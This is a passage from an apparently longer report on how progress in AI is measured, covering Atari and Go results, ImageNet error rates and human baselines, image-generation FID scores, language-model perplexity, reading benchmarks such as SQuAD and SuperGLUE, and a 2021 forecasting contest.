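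Small samples also bias the median. For the algorithm SPR, the median from five runs differed on average from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, on a scale where human play is 1. That was more than a third of SPR's average advantage over a competing algorithm. Some papers made comparisons harder still by reporting an agent's best score during training, while others reported its final score. This difference made one algorithm seem better than another, but the order reversed when Agarwal and colleagues scored both the same way.

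"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting a range of plausible values and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs. A single game like James Bond can't dominate this mean, and it varies less by chance than the median. On the full suite with 200 million frames, the ranges for several supposed improvements overlapped with those of the agents they were meant to beat.

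This makes the small steps in a graph of records doubtful, but not the large ones. R2D2's median was more than four times Ape-X's, which luck can't plausibly explain, but MuZero's 6% lead over R2D2 could be luck.

### Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In board games, players meet the same opponents under the same rules, which allows a better scale. An Elo rating turns the results of games into a number. If one player is rated D points above another, the expected share of points is

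1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. DeepMind, the company behind the Go program AlphaGo, published these ratings in 2017:

| Version | Date | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 |

The first two versions of AlphaGo are named after the professionals they defeated: Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, close to the 87% expected from their ratings.

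AlphaGo's rating rose at about the same pace before and after the Lee Sedol match in March 2016, which the public saw as a sudden breakthrough. It rose by 119 points a month up to the match and 112 a month from then until January 2017, after which the pace fell to 36. AlphaGo's arrival was a clearer jump. An early version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, which implies a lead of more than 1,000 points.

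Later progress is barely visible in Elo ratings. AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, used one algorithm for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero matched it in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being told the rules. Learning the rules from experience was a substantial advance, but MuZero appears almost level with AlphaZero on a graph of playing strength.

The best-known milestones in strategy video games were reached under special conditions. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 by two games to none in April 2019. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and could not use some items. OpenAI Five also read the game's state directly from the software, while its opponents looked at a screen.

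DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional StarCraft II player MaNa in all five matches shown in January 2019. It played on one map, as one of the game's three races, and could see every visible part of the map at once. MaNa then beat a version that had to move its view around as people do. By October, a version with a human-like view and limits on its speed could play all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The StarCraft milestone could be dated to January or October 2019, depending on which restrictions one accepts. If the standard is beating the world champion, it hasn't been reached yet.

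The results in Atari, Go, StarCraft and Dota have no common unit, so they can't be joined into one line of increasingly hard games. An Atari score compares an agent with a tester who practised for two hours, an Elo rating compares it with other players, and the Dota result is a single match against champions. The results also came from different systems with different training budgets. Their order partly reflects which games companies chose to work on, and they might have chosen StarCraft before Go.

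### Shape, rate and jumps

An exponential curve describes Atari progress reasonably well over several years, but not from year to year. The median score rose from DQN's 79% to MuZero's 2,041% in 57 months, an average of one doubling a year, in line with Dorner's estimate. Measuring only up to R2D2 gives a doubling every 9 months, while measuring up to June 2021, when MuZero still held the median record according to Fan, gives one every 16 months.

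GDI-H3 appeared after Dorner's data ended, so it offers a small test of the trends. At 200 million frames, doubling every 23 months from MuZero Reanalyze would give a median of about 1,300% by June 2021. GDI-H3 came fairly close, at 1,146%. With unlimited frames, doubling every 12 months from MuZero would give about 6,100%, three times the actual record. Time limits on play and researchers' growing focus on the hardest games probably both contributed to that gap.

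The efficiency figures are a safer basis for calculating a rate of progress than the scores. Ratios between frame counts are meaningful, but ratios between human-normalised scores aren't, because zero on that scale is the score from random play. Even then, the rate applies only to a particular target score.

Atari sample efficiency stalled in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and kept gaining more than 100 Elo points a month. The timing of progress in reinforcement learning differed even between games. A graph of Atari alone would show a pause in the year most people remember as the field's breakthrough, and a graph of Go alone would miss the large Atari gains of 2018.

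Researchers still use Atari in 2026, often to study how agents learn from little experience. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested five agents that learn a simulation of the game and practise inside it. New agents trained only in the finished simulations did much worse in the real game. One original agent scored 18.7 in Pong, but the new agent trained in its simulation scored −21, the lowest possible score. So a high game score doesn't show that an agent has learned an accurate model of the game. The researchers trained each of the five original agents only once.

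Much of the reinforcement learning done in 2025 and 2026 trains language models. Developers reward a model, for example, for answering a mathematics problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests. They report the results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so much recent progress in reinforcement learning appears in the record of language models.

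## The vision record

ImageNet dominates the record of computer vision from 2012 to 2022, much as Atari does in reinforcement learning. It tests whether a system can name what a photograph shows. Image generators have a separate record, with different measures and dates.

### The ImageNet contest and its two error rates

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used a subset of it with 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran them on 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

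A system gives each category a probability. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the most probable category differs from the official label. Top-5 error is the share for which the official label isn't among the five most probable. The contest ranked systems by top-5 error. If a cluttered photograph's official label is "desk" and a system's first guess is "monitor", the system makes a top-1 error even if the photograph does show a monitor. It makes no top-5 error if "desk" is its third guess.

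Allowing five guesses can also make the test too easy. ImageNet has five turtle categories (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*), so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be certain to include the right one.

The choice of error rate changes the apparent speed of progress. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) compares the 2015 network ResNet-152 with the 2017 network SENet-154 on the same photographs. Top-1 error fell by about a fifth, from 23.0% to 18.7%, while top-5 error fell by a third, from 6.7% to 4.5%.

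### From AlexNet to CoCa

| Date | System | Top-5 error | Top-1 error | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% | – | Yes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | – | No |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | – | No |
| December 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | – | No |
| 2017 (last contest) | SENet | 2.25% | – | No |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | 2.4% | 14.6% | Yes |
| January 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 1.2% | 9.8% | Yes |
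| May 2022 | CoCa | – | 9.0% | Yes |

The 2015 result comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), and the 2021 figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021).

Scores from before and after the contest ended in 2017 are not directly comparable. Until then, entries were scored on photographs with secret labels, and the later winners were ensembles. Afterwards, researchers tested on 50,000 other photographs with public labels, usually with a single network. This is why top-5 error seems to rise in 2018, from SENet's 2.25% to ResNeXt-101's 2.4%. SENet's figure came from an ensemble, and its best single network had an error of 3.6%, so ResNeXt-101 was a clear improvement.

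With so few top-5 errors left, researchers turned to top-1 accuracy. *CoCa* (2022) reports only top-1 accuracy for ImageNet, and Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) plots the same measure.

Some models in the vision record used extra training data from the start. AlexNet used it to reach an error of 15.3%, while the runner-up reached 26.2% without it. Without extra data, AlexNet's error was 16.4%, which reduces its lead from 10.9 percentage points to 9.8. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) call AlexNet's accuracy 41% higher than the runner-up's, but it was about 15% higher, and 41% is roughly the reduction in errors.

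From 2018, extra data became much more important. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) describes networks that first learned to predict the hashtags on nearly a billion Instagram photographs. This raised one network's ImageNet accuracy by 4.6 points, to 84.2%. A larger network from the same project, the ResNeXt-101 in the table, reached 85.4%, when the best result without extra data was 83.5%. By January 2021 the record had risen 4.8 points to 90.2% with extra data, and 3.0 points to 86.5% without it.

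CoCa's training set contained billions of images with labels or captions, and training took about five days on 2,048 specialised chips. It scored 91.0%, only slightly above five other systems from 2021 and 2022 that scored between 90.1% and 90.9%. With 50,000 test photographs, chance moves a score at this level by about 0.13 points, so the last record in the table could be luck. The curve is clearly flatter by then in percentage points, but whether progress was slowing depends on the scale used for the axis.

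### One person's score

The usual human baseline for ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked the user to choose five categories. That person, the first annotator, practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 was 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%.

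About 37% of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog. Another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. The human baseline therefore partly measures how well someone has learned ImageNet's categories. GoogLeNet was more prone than the annotator to errors on small or thin objects and on photographs altered by colour filters.

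In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by a Microsoft team, reported an error rate of 4.94%. It was the first published claim to have beaten the human figure. The difference is 0.16 points, but the human figure was measured on 1,500 photographs and is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. The team warned that the result didn't mean that machine vision was better than human vision in general, since its system still made mistakes that people would easily avoid. AI Index credits the milestone to residual networks, which the same group presented ten months later.

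The choice of person matters more than those ten months. Machines passed human performance in 2013 if the standard is the second annotator's error rate of 12.0%. Combining the two annotators makes the date later. At least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 photographs that both labelled, and no contest winner had a lower error rate until 2017. These photographs were somewhat easier than average, so even 2017 may be too early for that standard.

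Shankar and colleagues prepared their human labellers much better. Three members of the research team first reviewed the predictions of 72 models on 40,683 photographs and marked every acceptable label, so a photograph could have more than one. Five members of the team then studied the categories and wrote a guide to the difficult ones. Each of the five labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from a newer test set, and could consult 100 example pictures per category.

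On the ImageNet half, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. All five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. By this standard, models matched well-trained people around 2020, five years later than the date usually given.

People and models also failed on different photographs. Of the ten that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. On photographs of objects, four of the five people scored above 98%, while the best model scored 95.0%. Three of the five had seen the test photographs during the earlier review, although they then stayed away from them for six months. Having seen the photographs probably didn't decide the result, since the highest scorer was one of the two who had never seen them.

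These scores count any correct label, and the 5.1% figure is based on five guesses, so neither can serve as a human baseline for top-1 accuracy. A graph that switches from top-5 to top-1 therefore has no human reference line for its top-1 results.

### New photographs

Researchers tuned their systems on the same ImageNet photographs for years. They could have raised their scores by fitting the quirks of those photographs, without making systems any better at recognising objects. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs. They used the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions. They then tested published models on both sets:

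| Model | Top-1 accuracy, original | Top-1 accuracy, new | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Scores fell by 11 to 14 points for a wide range of models. The best model's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners.

The rankings, however, barely changed, and the gains carried over in full. The line that best fits the results is

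new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least.

If progress is graphed in percentage points, using the new photographs changes the height of the curve and makes it slightly steeper, but its shape is otherwise the same. A graph of proportional error reductions changes more, because errors fell by a factor of 2.5 from AlexNet to PNASNet on the original set and by a factor of 2.0 on the new one.

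Statistical bias explains part of the fall. Recht and colleagues chose photographs using the share of workers who agreed that a photograph matched its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured that agreement again and found that errors in the first measurement had biased the comparison. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points they studied remained unexplained.

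Something about the new photographs still lowers the accuracy of models more than that of trained people. Shankar and colleagues tested five people, and all five scored within one point of their ImageNet result on the new set. The best model fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, even though a photograph could have several correct labels.

Later systems reduced this weakness. *CoCa* reports results for a version given general training on labelled and captioned images but no further training for ImageNet. It scored 86.3% on the original photographs and 80.7% on the new ones, compared with the 75.6% predicted by the line fitted to older models. So part of the progress between 2018 and 2022 was in handling unfamiliar photographs, and a graph of the usual ImageNet score doesn't show that improvement.

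### Corrected labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, gave the old photographs new labels. For the 24,889 photographs where at least one of a group of models disagreed with the official label, they showed people up to eight candidate labels at a time and asked which applied. Five people judged each set of candidates. A prediction counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

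The early gains survived this check, but the later ones shrank:

| Step | Gain with official labels | Gain with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |
| ResNet-50 to NoisyStudent | 12.3 points | 7.6 points |

Each additional point on the official labels went with 0.86 points on the corrected labels among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The order of the models again changed little, but some leads disappeared. NoisyStudent, the best single model, was 0.8 points ahead of the next one on the official labels and level with it on the corrected ones.

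Beyer and colleagues conclude that recent models had partly learned the labellers' habits. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that recognised every object and chose among the valid labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time, so it must have learned which of several correct labels the labellers tended to pick.

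This weakening may not contradict Recht and colleagues, who found that gains carried over in full. Their best model had an original score of 82.9%, while NoisyStudent's was 88.4%, and much of the weakening appears at these higher scores. They also repeated the original labelling procedure, so their new labels probably had the same biases. A model that had learned those biases would have gained on both of their test sets.

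The weakening is also smaller as a proportion of errors. From ResNet-50 to NoisyStudent, errors fell by 51% on the official labels and 45% on the corrected ones. The corrected labels left less room for improvement, which explains some of the difference in points.

Other studies agree that the official labels had become a poor way to judge the best systems. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's public test photographs are wrong. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), people accepted a model's answer almost as often as the official label. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* had already suggested in 2017 that ImageNet was almost solved if top-5 error was the important measure.

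Models still make some clear mistakes, so "solved" is too strong. *When does dough become a bagel?*, from 2022, examines the remaining mistakes of models that scored about 97% when several labels were allowed. Nearly half of those mistakes were acceptable answers, but human reviewers judged 40% obviously wrong. The models therefore made clear errors on roughly 1% of photographs, far fewer than one would expect from CoCa's 9.0% top-1 error.

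### Generating images

An image generator has no correct answer to match, so researchers compare a large set of its pictures with a large set of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It uses a recognition network trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. It then compares the averages of those numbers in the two sets, and how they vary together:

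FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the real and generated pictures, C₁ and C₂ are tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in spreads. If the real pictures have an average of 5 and a spread of 2, and the generated ones have an average of 6 and a spread of 1, the FID is 1² + 1² = 2. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give 0.

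The first modern image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which date from 2014. One network produces pictures while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Diffusion models, which became dominant around 2021, learn to remove noise from pictures. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step.

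Four systems have these FIDs for pictures made from the captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Other researchers calculated AttnGAN's figure after its release, while the developers of the other three reported their own. The dates are those of the systems:

| Date | System | Type | Trained on COCO | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | AttnGAN | GAN | Yes | 35.5 |
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN | GAN | Yes | 9.3 |
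| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | No | 10.4 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | No | 7.3 |

A graph of records would leave out DALL-E 2, although its pictures did more than almost any others to make the public notice image generation. Unlike DALL-E 2, XMC-GAN had the advantage of training on COCO. The score also didn't measure DALL-E 2's ability to make larger pictures or draw scenes unlike anything in COCO. FIDs from different image collections aren't comparable. AI Index gives 25.4 as the best score on STL-10 in mid-2020, but we can't tell from this whether the generator that achieved it was better than AttnGAN.

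### Why there is no human zero

An FID of 0 represents the statistics of real photographs, not of images people make by hand. A skilled painter illustrating COCO's captions would probably get a very poor FID, because paintings have different visual features from photographs. People can take the same classification test as a machine, but for image generation it makes more sense to use them as judges.

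AI Index describes Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation, which bases its scores on people's ratings of generated images and is slower and more expensive than FID. A related test shows people a real picture and a generated one and asks which looks more realistic. If they choose the generated picture half the time, they can't tell the two apart. Imagen's developers ran a test of this kind with COCO captions, and people chose Imagen's picture about 40% of the time.

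Fifty percent is a natural reference point for whether pictures pass for photographs, but not for whether a machine draws as well as a person. How well pictures pass also depends on their subject. According to AI Index, generated faces were so good by 2018 that people found it hard to see further progress, while pictures of complicated scenes kept visibly improving for years.

### Two curves from one field

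Classification and generation improved by similar proportions at different times. Top-5 error on ImageNet fell by 77% between October 2012 and December 2015, or 38 months. The best FID on COCO captions fell by 79% between November 2017 and May 2022, or 54 months.

The difference in timing is better evidence than the difference in speed. FID is a squared distance between two sets of pictures, so cutting it by 79% isn't equivalent to removing 79% of errors. The starting points also depend partly on when researchers began reporting each measure. But the large gains in text-to-image generation came after 2015 in any reasonable units.

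Performance on ImageNet improved most just before and just after 2013, while most of the change that a casual observer would notice in image generation came at the end of the period. Anyone claiming that vision kept pace with games or language, or led them, therefore needs to specify which task they mean.

### Vision testing in 2025 and 2026

Systems soon did well on harder versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because earlier systems got them wrong, and in early 2021 AI Index expected to wait a couple of years for enough results to plot a trend. By May 2022, *CoCa* had reported 90.2% accuracy on it, without any training specific to the test.

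Many newer tests measure how well general-purpose models, which accept pictures as well as text, can read or reason about pictures. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), which covers 2025 and the first months of 2026, reports that benchmarks meant to last for years now saturate within months. One exception at the time was ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model got 50.6% right, compared with about 90% for people.

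Researchers generated more than 18,000 videos with Google DeepMind's Veo 3 to test what it could do beyond producing realistic footage. According to Stanford HAI, the model could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without being trained for either task. A measure of how closely its frames resemble real ones would miss both abilities.

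## The language record

No language benchmark covers the whole period as Atari does for games. The closest is a measure of word prediction on a small collection of newspaper articles, but that series splits around 2019, when models trained on vast amounts of other text took the record. From 2016 researchers also built a succession of reading tests, and systems usually passed the human baseline on each within about two years.

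### Perplexity

A language model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came:

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N words in the test text. Suppose the text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/64. The base-2 logarithms are −1, −3, −2 and −6, which average −3, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. A model that chose evenly among eight words each time would have the same perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction would give 1, but nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly.

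The usual benchmark is the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. It has 930,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a placeholder for all others (*genCNN*, 2015). Many papers also report results for dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps learning from the test text during evaluation. This lowers perplexity, so results with and without it belong in separate columns.

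| Date | System | Perplexity | With dynamic evaluation | Outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Recurrent network with word counts | 92.0 | – | No |
| 2014 | LSTM | 82.7 | – | No |
| 2016 | NAS Cell | 64.0 | – | No |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 51.1 | No |
| November 2017 | AWD-LSTM-MoS | 54.4 | 47.7 | No |
| August 2018 | AWD-LSTM-MoS+PDR | 53.8 | 47.3 | No |
| September 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 50.1 | 44.8 | No |
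| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | – | Yes |
| December 2021 | Dual mdLSTM | 51.2 | 44.6 | No |

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. The figures up to November 2017 come from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), and the next row comes from *Improved Language Modeling by Decoding the Past* (2018).

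The starting point is debatable. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) lists a perplexity of 124.7 for a recurrent network on its own. The 92.0 in the table is for a network combined with older methods, including counts of short word sequences. By the record of November 2017, perplexity had fallen 41% from 92.0, or 56% from 124.7. Papers' claims to a record don't settle which starting point to use. In March 2015, *genCNN* described an LSTM with a perplexity of 126 as the state of the art, although another LSTM had reached 82.7 the year before.

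For models that used no outside text, the record fell by about 13% a year from 2014 to 2017 and about 4% a year over the next two years, then stopped falling. *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (2021) improved on the Mogrifier LSTM by just 0.2 points, and only with dynamic evaluation.

### The break in the series

OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 20.5 without any training on the benchmark. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, this beat the previous record by 15 points. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model tested in the same way in 2019, had set that record at about 36. GPT-3 was far larger than the Mogrifier LSTM, with 175 billion weights compared with 24 million, and it learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with less than a million words.

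A graph therefore needs two lines, one showing that progress in language modelling had nearly stopped by 2020 and the other showing that perplexity had just fallen by about 42%. Joining them produces a jump whose size depends on the unit. From 2012 to 2019 perplexity fell by 42 points, more than the 30-point drop from the Mogrifier LSTM to GPT-3. But the logarithm in the formula measures uncertainty in bits per word, and on that scale the drop to GPT-3 (1.29 bits) is larger than the drop from 2012 to 2019 (0.88 bits).

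The line without outside text would also leave out the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) compares its network with Transformer-XL, which led on larger collections of text. Transformer-XL was about 3.5 points worse on the Penn Treebank, which has so little training text that an older design could do better.

Most of the other word-prediction tests became unusable for GPT-3. Its training data contained four Wikipedia-based tests in full and much of a fifth, so its developers left all five out. The Penn Treebank remained usable because its articles predate the modern internet.

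### Reading tests

Perplexity doesn't show whether a model can use what it reads. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test for this. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the article.

The score, called F1, gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave:

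F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the correct answer is "gravity". A system that answers "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. Under exact match, a stricter rule, it scores 0.

Later tests covered a wider range of tasks and subjects. GLUE averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE has eight harder tasks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.

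| Test | Launch | First score | Human baseline | Baseline passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0 (67.8 by August) | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| GLUE | Spring 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By July 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | March 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44 | 89.8 | December 2023 |

The SQuAD dates come from AI Index. The 51.0 figure is for version 1.0, on which results were similar. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the article doesn't answer, so systems also had to recognise when to give no answer. Google's Gemini Ultra was the system that passed the MMLU baseline, with a reported 90.0%.

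BIG-bench, a joint project with more than 200 tasks, appeared in June 2022, too late to give a curve for this period. Two months earlier, Google had reported that its PaLM model beat the average human rater across 58 of the tasks.

Systems passed GLUE's human baseline about six weeks after its publication. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put the baseline at 87.1 in late May 2019, when the best system scored 83.9. By early July the best score was 88.4. Much of that rise probably came from a single task, which tests whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to. The leading systems had all scored 65.1% on it, the result of always giving the most common answer. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that a way to generate extra training examples then raised the best score to 90.4%. GLUE's overall score is an average of nine tasks, so that gain added 2.8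 points. Without it, a system at 88.4 would have scored about 85.6, below the human baseline.

SuperGLUE's initial gap of 18 points between people and machines reflects how its designers chose the tasks as well as how far language systems had to go. Wang and colleagues tried candidate tasks on people and on BERT, a Transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT.

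### From training on each task to a few examples

Most models that set records on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE were trained on each task before being tested on it. From 2018, researchers usually trained a network on a large amount of ordinary text first. They then made a copy for each task and trained it further on that task's labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. One GLUE task had 364,000 examples.

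GPT-3 popularised a different procedure called few-shot testing, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the text with an answer. The model's weights don't change. Testing with no examples is called zero-shot. The number of examples can change a model's average score by about 15 points. GPT-3 averaged 42.6% across 42 benchmarks with no examples, 51.0% with one and 57.4% with several, according to AI Index.

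The switch breaks the series because the newer models faced a harder version of the old tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 paper on natural language understanding (NLU) by Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, collects ChatGPT's zero-shot scores on five SuperGLUE tasks, which average 77. On the same tasks, the BERT-based baseline from May 2019 averages 77 or 78, depending on how one task is scored, and the leading fine-tuned system averages 92. A SuperGLUE graph would therefore show ChatGPT, released in late 2022, at about the level of the 2019 baseline.

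The improvement was in the ability to do a task without special training. MMLU measures this better, since GPT-3's 44% and GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 both came from few-shot testing, but its record begins only in 2020. A graph for 2013 to 2022 has to use fine-tuned scores for the earlier years, and it should start a new, labeled line where the procedure changes.

### Machine translation and BLEU

Researchers have scored translation automatically for longer than they have used any of these tests. The standard measure, BLEU, compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations. It calculates the share of the machine's sequences of one, two, three and four words that also occur in a human version. It then combines the four shares and lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short.

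BLEU measures how much wording a machine translation shares with a human one, so a good translation can score badly. If the human version is "the doctor came late" and the machine produces "the physician arrived late", two of the machine's four words match and none of its word pairs do. People don't always prefer the system with the higher BLEU score, and automatic scores are least reliable for comparing the best systems, as Declerck and colleagues explain. Later automatic measures agree better with human judgments. A rising BLEU curve is reasonable evidence of progress while translations are poor, but much weaker evidence once they are good.

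The problem also affects tasks other than translation. Wang and colleagues required every SuperGLUE task to have an automatic score that matches human judgement well, which ruled out some writing tasks. The main language benchmarks of the period therefore largely left out text generation.

### Who set the human baselines

| Test | People | Preparation | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers | Advised to answer 5 questions in 2 minutes | $9 |
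| GLUE | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 20 examples per task | $17 |
| SuperGLUE: yes/no questions and five other tasks | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 30 examples per task | $23.75 |
| SuperGLUE: news questions (ReCoRD) | 2,257 crowdworkers | Written guidelines | $3.60 |
| SuperGLUE: multi-sentence questions (MultiRC) | Four native speakers, majority | Not stated | Not stated |

The crowdworkers had far less preparation than the systems. They had seen 20 examples each and scored 87.1 on GLUE, while BERT scored 80.5. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its score fell to 68.5. BERT beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 F1 points on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, which has 364,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the official labels. When they kept only the examples on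 which all five workers agreed, BERT's overall deficit grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

The human score also depends on the expertise of the people tested. In a GLUE task about grammar, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 and an earlier group of linguistics doctoral students scored 71.3. The best system in May 2019 scored 65.4, just below the crowdworkers but well below the students.

Estimates of human performance on SQuAD vary widely, even for the same kind of worker. Rajpurkar and colleagues first gave human F1 as 86.8%. *NewsQA* (2016) cites 90.5% as the SQuAD team's figure but reports 80.7% from a different method, and the figure on the later leaderboard was 91.2%. The best published system in November 2016 scored 77.8%, 2.9 points below the lowest of these estimates. Choosing 80.7% as the threshold would probably make the date of "human-level" reading more than a year earlier.

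People look even worse on exact match, where they score 82.3% (*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, 2020). They often select a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the official answer, whereas a system trained on tens of thousands of answers can learn where SQuAD's workers usually started and ended theirs. That may be why the best systems lead people by 8.3 points on exact match but by only about 4 on F1.

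Declerck and colleagues list further problems with SuperGLUE. People saw only a sample of each test, so people and systems mostly answered different questions. For the yes/no task, the sample was 100 questions, about 3% of the total, which leaves the human score of 89% uncertain by about three points. A rough calculation combining such errors across the eight tasks makes the human average uncertain by about 0.7 points, which is more than the 0.5-point lead of the system that passed it in January 2021.

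Some official answers are also wrong. One question asks what affects a change in motion, and the answer key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass". A person can only get such a question right by luck, though a system may learn patterns in the errors. Models also found shortcuts on several tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, partly because crowdworkers tended to use negative words when writing contradictions.

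Declerck and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman language understanding lacked adequate support, but that the evidence didn't show people were better either. On a graph, "passed the human baseline" therefore marks the date when a particular score exceeded that of a particular group of workers.

MMLU's 89.8% baseline is instead an estimate of expert performance, based on roughly the 95th-percentile score among people who took each exam. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%, so GPT-3 was already ahead of them at the start.

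### A forecasting contest

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four AI benchmarks by the end of June 2022. Two tested language models: MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The other two tested vision: recognising actions in videos and classifying small pictures altered to mislead the system.

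| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

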